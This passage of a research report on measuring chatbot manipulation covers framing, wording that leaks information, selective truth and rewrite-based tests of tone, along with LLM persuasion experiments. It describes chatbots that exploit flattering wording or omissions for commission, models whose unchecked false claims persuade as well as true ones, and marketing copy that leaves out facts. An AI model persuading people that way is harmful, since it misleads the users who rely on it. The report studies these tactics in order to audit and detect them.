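The paper illustrates the power of framing with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 otherwise, while the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.33. The prosecutor always recommends conviction if the defendant is guilty, and does so half the time if he is innocent. (The paper swaps guilty and innocent when it describes this scheme, but only this version produces its numbers.) When the judge hears a recommendation to convict, the weight on guilt is 0.33 and the weight on innocence is 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.335. Innocence is slightly more likely,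 so the judge acquits, and the prosecutor never gets a conviction.

Suppose the prosecutor's style of argument raises the judge's prior for guilt from 0.33 to one third. The two weights become equal, and the model breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, so the judge convicts whenever the prosecutor recommends it. The prosecutor's payoff rises from 0 to about 0.66, whereas an error-free judge would have convicted nobody.

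Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical. If the signaling scheme is fixed and includes a signal that the sender might send in any state, then for almost all payoffs the sender's expected payoff is a discontinuous function of the belief that the framing induces. The receiver has a limited number of actions and switches between them at a threshold, so a tiny change in belief can change what he does. This is a problem for a persuader who has to predict people's beliefs and for an auditor who estimates D from predicted beliefs. The problem is smaller for the shares in the Fund B example, because users have different thresholds and the jumps average out, but it remains when judging a single user.

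They also prove that finding the best framing for a fixed signaling scheme is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This holds even if the sender can induce any belief and knows exactly which framing produces it. The problem is hard because the same prior has to work for every signal. For example, a belief that sells the discounted jackets may put people off the full-price ones. This result offers little reassurance, because a manipulator can succeed without finding the best framing.

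If the sender can choose the framing and the signaling scheme together, the payoff becomes continuous. When the judge's prior for guilt is 0.33, the prosecutor can recommend conviction for 49 percent of innocent defendants instead of 50. The judge then follows the recommendation, and the prosecutor's payoff is 0.66, almost the same as with the other prior. Small errors in predicting the receiver's belief therefore reduce the sender's payoff only slightly, and Dütting and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a near-optimal solution in only somewhat worse than polynomial time.

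Suppose the sender can use framing to induce any belief and cares only about the receiver's action, as the prosecutor does. The sender's best plan is then to choose a framing that makes the desired action look best and send signals that reveal nothing. The prosecutor would convince the judge that most defendants are guilty and recommend conviction every time. So a persuader needs evidence only because there are limits to what framing can make people believe.

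### An experiment with slogans

For their experiment, Dütting and colleagues invented a mountaineering brand called Himalaya, based on the real brand Patagonia, that is trying to sell outerwear to fashion-conscious shoppers. The framing was a slogan and a product description of at most 100 words. The signals were advertisements with or without a discount, or no advertisement.

A language model wrote a framing, and a second model, GPT-5.2, estimated the probabilities that the target shoppers would then assign to the clothes being chic or merely functional, and durable or not. A solver worked out the best discount policy for those beliefs, and another model scored the framing for accuracy. The first model then used the results to improve the framing, and the cycle repeated. Dütting and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 as writers. Both started from Patagonia's own text and improved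 on its score. Claude, whose best slogan was "City Sharp. Mountain Ready.", did better than GPT-5.2.

To check the estimated beliefs, the researchers asked 55 people recruited online to compare the product categories in pairs, and derived probabilities from their answers. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to these, and Claude's ranked the categories in the same order. But the participants judged only Patagonia's original text, by guessing what the target shopper would think. Nobody tested the new slogans on people, so the evidence that they are an improvement comes from GPT-5.2.

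The instructions also told the writing model that it could leave facts out and that this could sometimes help, and the accuracy score did not penalize omissions. Claude's best description, for a range that includes ski jackets, never mentions that the jackets are waterproof. "Framing" in this experiment therefore includes choosing which facts to mention. The formal model separates what the sender fixes in advance from what varies with the state of the world, which is different from separating content from wording.

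### Wording chosen after seeing the facts

A chatbot that answers a question about Fund B looks at the record before it words its answer. Dütting and colleagues call a framing that depends on the state "a strange object" and say it is "functionally no different than signaling". So in their model, if the chatbot's choice between u1 and u2 depends on what it knows, that choice is part of s, and an error-free reader should update on it.

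The psychologists Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, make the same point about people. Researchers usually define a framing effect as a case where logically equivalent descriptions lead to different decisions. But a listener who hears that the fund made money in eight years also learns that the speaker chose to tell her so, and "the speaker said u1" is a different fact from "the speaker said u2". Sher and McKenzie say that a speaker's choice of wording "leaks" information when a listener can learn something relevant to her decision from it, and they call two descriptions information equivalent if the choice between them leaks nothing. They argue that responding differently to two descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are equivalent in this stricter sense.

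Their experiments suggest that ordinary wording reveals quite a lot about a speaker's expectations, because people tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. Participants rolled a die six times and described the outcome. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When the die came up black three times, 83 percent of participants described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36 percent did if it had five.

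Listeners respond to this habit. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass of water and an empty one, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. In a third experiment, participants describing a research team to a supervisor were much more likely to report its success rate if the team was brilliant than if it was hopeless, even though the rate was the same.

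A user who hears that Fund B had two losing years may reasonably suspect that two is a lot. Gorin's elderly patient may have reasoned the same way. If she took the mortality figure as a sign that her doctor thought the treatment futile, she understood him correctly.

Leakage does not explain every framing effect. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people if nothing is done. One programme is certain to save 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most people choose the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. Sher and McKenzie found some leakage in this problem too. Of the participants who preferred the certain programme, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But Sher and McKenzie consider the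 evidence too thin to say whether leakage accounts for the effect.

Simpler cases also have rival explanations. Minced beef sounds better as "75% lean" than as "25% fat", and a common explanation, which Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast with pragmatic inference, is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Another, which Leong (2017) describes, is that "lean" leads people to think of the good points first, which brings more of them to mind. On either account the shift in opinion is an error. Pragmatic inference and errors like these could easily operate in the same person, and we can't tell from the share of users who buy after u1 how much each contributes.

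### What leakage does to the exploitation figure

Suppose chatbots know more about Fund B than its yearly record, and that some of them rate it well. Those that do say u1 80 percent of the time and u2 otherwise. Those that don't say u1 30 percent of the time. A reader who starts out thinking it equally likely that her chatbot rates the fund well or badly should update after u1 to

P(rates it well | u1) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.73

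After u2 the same calculation gives 0.22. The two sentences describe the same record but justify very different beliefs about what the chatbot thinks.

Suppose the share of error-free readers who buy is 0.30 plus 0.40 times this probability. At a probability of one half, the share is 0.50, as in the original example. It rises to 0.59 after u1 and falls to 0.39 after u2. Real users buy at rates of 0.60 and 0.40, so D is only 0.01 in both cases. Sensible inference therefore explains nearly all of the effect originally attributed to framing.

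The inference is sensible only if the chatbot actually chooses its words this way. The next table compares that chatbot with one that strongly favours u1 and one that always says u1.

| Chatbot's policy | Says u1 if it rates the fund well | Says u1 if it doesn't | Justified belief after u1 | Error-free share buying | D(u1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording follows opinion | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.59 | +0.01 |
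| Mostly flattering | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.51 | +0.09 |
| Always flattering | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The sentence, the users and their purchases are the same in every row. If the system always says u1, its wording carries no information about its opinion, and a user who still updates to 0.73 is wrong about its policy.

The error-free reader therefore has to know the policy. If she knew only how speakers usually choose their words, she would update to 0.73 in every row. D would then be 0.01 even for the chatbot that always flatters, so it would not reflect how that chatbot takes advantage of a good conversational habit. Real users can't be expected to know a chatbot's policy, but an auditor can estimate it by asking about many funds of known quality and counting how often the chatbot describes the good ones and the bad ones by their winning years. The policy also affects meaning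 classes, since u1 and u2 can share a class under the last policy but not under the first.

People adjust to speakers they have reason to distrust. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, paired 146 students. In each pair, one described a quantity and the other used the description to guess its previous normal level. In the first 16 rounds, both scored when the guess was right. Describers chose informative wordings, and guessers drew the right inferences from them. In the next 16, the describer scored only when the guess was wrong. Describers stopped choosing their wordings consistently, and guessers no longer drew systematically different conclusions from different wordings. The study was small and reported on a conference poster, and all pairs played the cooperative rounds first. But the result fits the theory and shows why a hidden commission matters. The students were playing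 under rules that set them against each other, whereas a user who doesn't know that the chatbot earns money from Fund B has no reason to stop trusting its choice of words.

Defaults can leak information in the same way. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, point out that a person or institution usually chooses the default, and that this choice tends to convey useful information. If a government makes organ donation the default, citizens may conclude that it recommends donating, so some of the extra registrations could come from that inference instead of inertia.

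The boundary between content and framing is hard to draw. Fisher (2020) discusses the view that alternative frames convey different information pragmatically, through the speaker's choice of words rather than their literal meaning. If that information is relevant to the user's decision, u1 and u2 have the same literal content but different overall content. They are different framings of the same content only when the speaker's choice between them is uninformative. Whether two sentences differ only in framing therefore depends on the speaker's policy as well as on the sentences themselves.

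### Confident and warm answers

Tone can be informative in the same way. Suppose a chatbot states half of its claims confidently and half hesitantly, and is right about 90 percent of the confident ones and 50 percent of the hesitant ones. Readers then have good reason to trust the confident claims more. If the developer trains the chatbot to sound confident about everything, without improving its accuracy, only 70 percent of its confident claims are right, and a reader who still expects 90 percent overestimates their accuracy by 20 points. The chatbot's confidence was part of the content before this training, when a number could have replaced it, but afterward it is only tone because it no longer separates more accurate claims from less accurate ones.

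Warmth is a less clear case because it is evidence about the adviser, not the fund. Among people, warm advice more often comes from someone who wishes you well, so it's reasonable to trust a kind friend over a brusque salesman. A chatbot that is warm to everyone gives no such evidence. Its users may still enjoy the conversation more as a matter of taste, but that shouldn't affect whether they buy Fund B. If it does, the difference is exploitation, and D measures it correctly.

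We can therefore test whether the error-free reader should ignore a feature by asking whether it would have been the same if the facts had been different. A chatbot's name, its greeting and a fixed cheerful manner do not vary with the facts, so they behave like c in the model. So does a manner that varies only with the user. If a chatbot is warmer to lonely people, its warmth gives no information about the fund, but it may still lead more of them to buy it. Dütting and colleagues' model allows for this, because the same framing can produce different beliefs in different consumers.

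The test also helps with the ambiguous u5 ("Everyone is moving into Fund B, and you will regret missing it"). If the chatbot says this only when a fund is popular and about to close to new investors, the urgency is evidence that an error-free reader should take into account. If the chatbot says it about every fund every day, an error-free reader should treat it as no answer. In that case, D(u5) is 0.70 minus the share of error-free readers who would buy after hearing nothing.

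The test requires knowing what the chatbot would have said if the facts had been different. A separate problem is whether experimenters can change the tone of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

### True statements that mislead

A speaker can also mislead by choosing which facts to give. Suppose a woman is waiting to board a plane, and an acquaintance who wants her seat truthfully tells her that two airliners crashed this month. If airlines make three million flights a month, two crashes imply a risk of less than one in a million, so someone who weighed the news correctly would board. If the woman panics and cancels, D is positive. We can see this without separating content from wording, because the content alone caused the overreaction.

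But the remark may also work by implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that implicature works because listeners assume speakers are cooperative, and so that their remarks are relevant. The woman may infer that the crashes involved the airline or the type of plane she was about to board, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention them now. If they didn't, the acquaintance has got her to believe something false by saying something true. Most people would make this inference, so an error-free reader who knew only how people usually talk would make it too, and D would miss the deception. A reader who knew that this man mentions crashes to anyone whose seat he wants would not make the inference.

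Linguists have found the same gap in definitions based on lying. Maillat and Oswald (2009), in *Defining Manipulative Discourse*, describe a speaker who states a true proposition A to hide another truth, B, which would count against him. They conclude that truth is not a sufficient test for manipulation. They also imagine a seriously ill man with a phobia of needles, whose friend persuades him to go to hospital for a new treatment without mentioning that it is an injection. They consider this manipulation even though it serves his main interest, getting better. D could also count this as manipulation, because it compares choices and not welfare, but only if the error-free reader notices what the friend left out.

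Game theorists have studied how a listener should treat omissions. *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents* (van Rooij and de Jaegher, 2013) reviews persuasion games, in which a sender may choose what to reveal but may only say true things. A credulous listener believes the message and infers nothing more, while a sceptical one assumes the worst that the message allows. If a seller says that Fund B made money in each of the last six years, a sceptic concludes that it lost money the year before that, since otherwise the seller would have said seven.

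In the standard version of the game, the listener's best strategy is scepticism, which leads the seller to reveal everything. A seller with an excellent product will prove it, so the listener infers from silence that a product is less than excellent. The seller with the next-best product then gains by proving its quality, and so on down, a process known as unraveling. Van Rooij and de Jaegher observe that the theory therefore predicts that manipulation by communication is impossible, which conflicts with everyday experience. They suggest relaxing the assumptions that everyone is completely rational, that everyone knows what game is being played, and that the wording of a problem makes no difference.

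Even a perfectly rational listener can make mistakes when there is a limit on what the speaker can say. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a speaker sees five coin tosses and can show the listener only two of them. The listener wants to act only if at least three were heads. If she acts whenever he shows her two heads, she is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible outcomes. If she acts only when he shows her two consecutive heads, she is wrong in 5, and no rule avoids mistakes entirely. A chatbot's answer has a similar limit, because no reply can include everything about a fund.

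Readers can also be too sceptical of an omission, because the speaker may not know the missing fact. Suppose half of all funds have high fees, and a chatbot knows a fund's fees 80 percent of the time. It mentions them only when it knows they are low. In a hundred cases, it will say nothing about fees in 60. Fifty of those funds have high fees, and the chatbot knew this about 40 of them. The probability of high fees after silence is therefore 50/60, or about 0.83. A credulous reader keeps an estimate of 0.50, and a sceptic raises it to 1.

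Whether selective truth counts as exploitation depends on which of these readers is free of error. If the error-free reader believes only what the chatbot says, she and an ordinary user both put the probability of high fees at 0.50, and D is zero. Separating content from wording doesn't help here, because the wording is not at fault. If she knows the chatbot's policy, she puts the probability at 0.83 and buys less often than the ordinary user, so D is positive. By this standard, a chatbot that never mentions fees, high or low, does not exploit anyone by its silence, although a better chatbot would mention them.

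### When people care about descriptions

This report has so far covered users who respond to wording because they draw an inference from it or make a mistake. A user might also care how things are described. In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass develop a version of game theory in which payoffs depend on descriptions in some language. They define a "situation" as a maximal set of statements in that language that can all be true together, and each player's payoff depends on the situation. Players can prefer one state of the world to another only if their language can express the difference.

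Many of the interesting languages are coarse. Shoppers tend to ignore the difference between $3.98 and $3.99 but take the difference between $3.99 and $4.00 seriously. Bjorndahl and colleagues also note that even experienced doctors are influenced by whether a treatment is described in terms of survival or mortality.

The language can also describe beliefs. In one example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will be a surprise. He gets 1 if he proposes when she isn't expecting it or holds off when she is, and 0 otherwise. Bjorndahl and colleagues show that games of this kind need not have a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies that no player wants to change. Bob's game has none if "expecting" means being certain. If he is sure to propose, Alice expects it, so he would rather wait. If there is any chance that he won't, she isn't certain, so he would rather propose. If the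 model treated her expectation as a matter of degree, there would be an equilibrium in which he decides by tossing a coin.

These preferences are a problem for D because the error-free reader has the same tastes as the real user. Some patients would rather not hear their odds, so an accurate answer can be worse for them than silence even if they make no error. A seller might also argue that his customers like owning a fund that "made money in 8 of the last 10 years" and dislike owning one that "lost money in 2". If he is right, error-free readers would buy at the same rates as real users, 0.60 after u1 and 0.40 after u2, and D would be zero for both.

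The formal definition provides a good reply to the seller. A situation contains every true statement that the language can express, whether or not anybody says it. Fund B made money in eight years and lost money in two whichever sentence the chatbot uses, so a user whose language includes both statements is in the same situation after hearing either one, and her payoff from owning the fund is the same. The chatbot's choice of sentence could change that payoff only by changing the terms in which she thinks about the fund, and in these games the language is fixed.

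The reply is weaker when the user thinks in coarse categories. Suppose she sorts investments only into "safe" and "risky" and buys only safe ones. The chatbot can call Fund B "fairly safe" or "somewhat risky", and she has no finer description to check either label against. The label settles her decision, but the fund's record doesn't determine which label is correct. An error-free reader with the same two categories would need a boundary between them, and the user doesn't have one. D is therefore undefined here, even if the auditor knows the chatbot's policy and every fact about the fund.

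## Testing framing and tone by rewriting the text

An auditor who suspects that a chatbot's warm tone leads people to buy Fund B can take one of its answers and ask a language model to make it warmer and change nothing else. She then shows the original to one randomly chosen group of readers and the rewrite to another. If 54 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second buy the fund, she attributes the extra 6 points to warmth. Random assignment means the two groups differ only by chance. With enough readers, she can therefore be confident that the rewrite caused the difference in purchases, but she can't tell which of the changes in the text was responsible.

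A rewrite meant to change only the tone usually changes other things too. Suppose she asks for a warmer version of u3, which reports both the eight winning years and the two losing ones, and gets "Great question! Fund B has been good to its investors, with gains in 8 of the last 10 years and only two losing ones." This is warmer, but it is also longer, adds an opinion ("good to its investors"), and suggests with the word "only" that two losing years are few. Similarly, a request for a less confident version could turn "made money" into "may have made money", which is a different claim. The difference in purchases measures the effect of tone only if length, detail and certainty stayed the same or made no difference to readers.

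### Attributes that come with the one under study

Social scientists face this problem whenever they use texts as treatments. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) discusses an experiment in which people read a candidate's biography and rate the candidate from 0 to 100. A researcher who wants to know the effect of military service might write a hundred biographies, some of which mention it. She can randomize which biography each person reads, but she can't randomize military service itself, because it always comes with the rest of a biography. She also needs a rule, called a codebook function g, for reducing each text T to the features she cares about. Here g(T) is 1 if the biography mentions military service and 0 if it doesn't.

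The difference in average ratings is the effect of military service only under an assumption called sufficiency, which two of the paper's authors, Fong and Grimmer, had developed in earlier work:

if g(T) = g(T′), then the average response to T = the average response to T′

Texts with the same coded features must therefore get the same response on average, whatever else they contain. The assumption fails if two biographies both say that the candidate served in the military and one adds that he was dishonourably discharged. g codes both as 1, but readers will respond to them differently. If g records only whether the chatbot's answer is warm, sufficiency fails when some warm answers call the fund "good to its investors" and others don't.

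The auditor could add length, detail and certainty to her codebook, though she can never list every feature. She would then have to choose the lengths and levels of detail at which to measure the effect of warmth. Egami and colleagues recommend averaging over the other features with weights that the analyst chooses, so the result depends partly on those weights.

They also warn against writing the codebook after seeing the results. If the auditor reads the answers that sold best and defines "pushy" by what they have in common, she will find that pushiness sells even if the pattern is a coincidence. They recommend splitting the texts, developing the codebook on one half, and using the other half only once, to estimate the effect.

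### Rewriting the rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction for imperfect rewrites. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's responses and stand in for human preferences during training. To measure how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute such as sentiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite responses, changing only that attribute, but it usually corrected spelling mistakes too. They therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one of them with the original.

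Let Re(*a*, warm) be the answer *a* after a model has rewritten it to be warm. In the terms of the template, the two estimates are

single rewrite = P(choice | Re(*a*, warm)) − P(choice | *a*)

double rewrite = P(choice | Re(*a*, warm)) − P(choice | Re(Re(*a*, warm), neutral))

In an invented example, the chatbot's original answer is neutral in tone and badly written, and half of its readers buy Fund B. A warm tone raises the share of buyers by 2 percentage points, and clear writing raises it by 6. The rewriter makes every answer it rewrites clearer.

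| Version | Tone | Writing | Share buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Neutral | Messy | 0.50 |
| Rewritten to be warm | Warm | Clear | 0.58 |
| Rewritten again to be neutral | Neutral | Clear | 0.56 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, four times the true effect of warmth. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02, which is correct because the rewriter has tidied both texts.

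Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening, it also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore wrongly suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

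Their proof that the method works relies on two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter in the example, instead of tidying, adds "good to its investors" whenever it makes an answer warmer and deletes it whenever it makes one neutral, and that this phrase accounts for the 6 points. The shares are then 0.50, 0.58 and 0.50, and the double rewrite gives 0.08, the same error as before. The correction removes only the effects of changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, so it misses a claim that is added with warmth and deleted with it. For an auditor of manipulation, this kind of error is more worrying.

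The other assumption is that the unwanted changes add to the score separately, without altering the attribute's effect. If readers like warmth in a messy answer but find it slick in a polished one, the double rewrite measures the effect of warmth in polished answers, which may not be the ones the chatbot gives. Reber and colleagues present both assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, not as necessary, and they admit that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

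RATE was built for reward models, not human readers. A reward model can score every version of a text, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Reading one version can change how a person responds to the next, so each version needs its own group of readers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point effect in the example, the auditor would need about 9,600 readers per version, compared with about 400 for a 10-point effect. We also have less reason to expect separate, additive effects in people than in reward models.

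### Varying warmth and confidence

Two recent experiments came close to changing the tone of a chatbot's answers while keeping the facts the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a city that was considering a flood barrier. Their 407 British participants read an expert assessment, decided whether to approve the budget the experts recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which used the same pre-written counterarguments with everyone. With some participants, the assistant was warm, praising their questions and using emojis. With others, it explained the arguments using analogies from their jobs or hobbies. A group of about 100 got neither, and another group got both.

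The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth reduced the drop in confidence by about 7 points, and so did adding only tailoring. Adding both reduced it by about 3.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance. So warmth made the untailored assistant about 7 points less persuasive and the tailored one about 4 points more persuasive. Its average effect therefore depends on how much weight the analyst gives to tailored and untailored answers. If half of a chatbot's answers are tailored, warmth reduces its persuasiveness by about 1.5 points on average, and if nine in ten are, warmth increases it by about 3.

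These estimates are uncertain. The effect of warmth was smaller than the smallest effect the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting. Although the arguments were fixed, tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and tailoring made the answers easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant. They point out that this doesn't settle the question, because length and readability changed along with the tone.

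Of the participants who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 percent rejected it after the conversation, and neither warmth nor tailoring made a detectable difference. The assistant's arguments seem to have mattered much more than its manner, but the study had no control group that made the decision twice without talking to an assistant.

Confidence had a larger effect in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025). The 304 American participants rated each of 24 statements from 0 to 100, read an AI response to it, and rated it again. Half the statements were factual and half were matters of opinion. Less detailed responses had one citation and one key fact, while more detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. The language model's usual wording was the medium-confidence version. To lower or raise the confidence, Wu and colleagues had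 a language model add hedges, such as "It is not clear", or assertive phrases, such as "Undoubtedly", with the aim of leaving the content unchanged.

Participants moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points on average after hedged responses, 15.6 after ordinary ones and 13.2 after assertive ones. Adding detail increased the shift by about 3.7 points, so removing the hedges had at least as much effect as adding facts. Assertive wording did not increase the shift further, and assertive responses were no more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides.

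Hedges and confident wording can both help readers judge how reliable an answer is. The hedges in this experiment didn't, because the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct, whether it hedged or not. A reader who knew that would have ignored the hedges, so their effect was an error of the kind D measures. It made people too slow to accept true answers, which is a harm of badly calibrated confidence but not what most people mean by manipulation.

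Neither experiment tested emotional appeals, such as the urgency in u5 ("you will regret missing it"). The closest evidence comes from much larger studies of political persuasion, but those did not hold the facts fixed.

### The number of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. In the treatment conversations, the model followed one of eight randomly chosen prompts. One was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others were instructions to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, draw out the participant's views before arguing, or present plenty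 of facts and evidence.

The prompt that asked for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts that asked for moral appeals and for listening first did significantly worse than the basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the conversations. Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions, and for 75 percent among models that had been through their developers' own training. Personalization added only about 0.4 points in total.

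This evidence is strong but indirect, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the prompts, not the number of claims. The sufficiency problem arises here again, since a prompt that asks for facts may also make a model sound more serious or argue more clearly, and the figure of 0.30 would then include those effects. The correlation of 0.76 between claims and persuasion across prompts is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

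A later series of experiments comes closer to testing the cause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had practised against the AI. The AI beat the debaters by about 4 points. It also wrote 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 50 to 60 words and took more than a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and response speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

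Slowing the AI down changed several things at once, as a careless rewrite does. Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. They also felt about 7 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation about 6 points less. So lost information may not explain all of the lost persuasiveness. Still, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness across 13 conditions (R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans did. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found that psychological tactics did not reliably go with larger effects, and Google DeepMind found the same for manipulative cues.

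### Accuracy and the choice of facts

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying what look like facts, the accuracy and choice of those facts matter much more than tone. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. But only 62 percent of its claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts.

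A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every claim, accurate or not, moves a real reader by 0.30 points, while an error-free reader responds the same way to accurate claims and ignores inaccurate ones. With 10 claims, 22 percent of them inaccurate, the exploitation is 10 × 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.7 points. With 25 claims, 38 percent of them inaccurate, it is about 2.9 points, roughly four times as much. A test that rewrote only the tone would not have detected this increase.

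The assumption that people respond to false claims much as they do to true ones is realistic. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason chatbots are persuasive. In one condition of the 2025 experiments, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary request for facts. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the 2025 analysis also found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive.

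An auditor can check accuracy without recruiting any readers. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100, and on a sample of 198 messages its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The choice of facts is harder to audit, because a chatbot can give ten true reasons to buy Fund B and leave out every reason not to. The auditor could still test the effect of that choice by replacing five of the favourable facts with five unfavourable ones, keeping the tone and the number of claims the same. Choosing the unfavourable facts takes the same judgment as writing a neutral statement.

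Counting claims misses the effect of framing. u1 and u2 each make one accurate claim, so a fact-checker would rate them the same, although more users buy after u1. The experiments also mostly measured political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, such as signing a petition. Buying a fund is also an action, so urgency might matter more in a sales conversation than in an argument about policy.

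## Definitions that drop the comparison between utterances

Most of the difficulties so far come from comparing one text with another. Four kinds of definition seem to avoid this by focusing on what a system's training rewards, whether its answers contain known manipulative techniques, whether it is pursuing a hidden goal, or whether the user understands the matter better afterwards. In practice, applying any of them to a particular answer tends to require an alternative set, a reference or the division between content and manner again.

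### What training rewards

Carroll and colleagues describe a common way to analyse incentives, the causal influence diagram, which is a network of nodes joined by arrows. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent what its training rewards, and structure nodes represent anything else that matters, such as a user's beliefs. An arrow means that one node affects another. For a chatbot that earns commission on Fund B, the diagram includes the chain

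answer → user's belief about the fund → purchase → commission

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can affect its reward by affecting X. *MONA* (2025), a paper about training systems that act over many steps, restates Everitt and colleagues' criterion that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. The table applies this criterion to four invented chatbots.

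| What training rewards | Path from answer to reward | Incentive to change the user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Fund B | answer → her belief about the fund → purchase → commission | Yes |
| Her rating of the conversation | answer → her satisfaction → rating | Only if her beliefs affect her satisfaction |
| A fact-checker's score for the answer | answer → score | No |
| Her mark in a test on investing | answer → her knowledge → mark | Yes |

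This table can be filled in without a list of possible answers or a reference utterance, but it doesn't show whether any single answer is manipulative. The commission chatbot has the same incentive whether it says u1 ("made money in 8 of the last 10 years"), the balanced u3 or the sales talk u5, because the diagram describes its training, not its words. It may never have learned to exploit its users, and so give u3 every time. The fact-checked chatbot might give u1 every time, since u1 is accurate.

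The first and last rows of the table also have the same structure, although one chatbot sells a fund and the other teaches. The criterion depends only on whether the arrows exist, and misleading someone and teaching her both work by changing what she believes. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* separates the two by also considering the target's welfare. A system has a manipulation incentive if it has an incentive to influence another player's action and that influence lowers the other player's utility. If the influence raises it, the incentive is cooperative. This definition needs a baseline for "lowers", such as the utility the user would have had without the influence.

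The distinction between content and manner returns when someone chooses the diagram's nodes. Suppose we are happy for a chatbot to have an incentive to change what a user knows, but not how frightened she is. The diagram then needs separate nodes for knowledge and fear, but a sentence such as "you could lose your savings" affects both. Carroll and colleagues warn that the choice of nodes is often ambiguous, and that a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system may not be clearly separable.

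Diagrams are more useful for designing training than for judging answers. According to *MONA*, a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every later state and reward. A chatbot trained this way on ten-message conversations could gain from using its first message to make the user more receptive to the tenth. The *MONA* method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which removes the incentive to control states beyond the next one. The incentive to control the next state remains, so a chatbot that earns commission immediately could still gain from u1.

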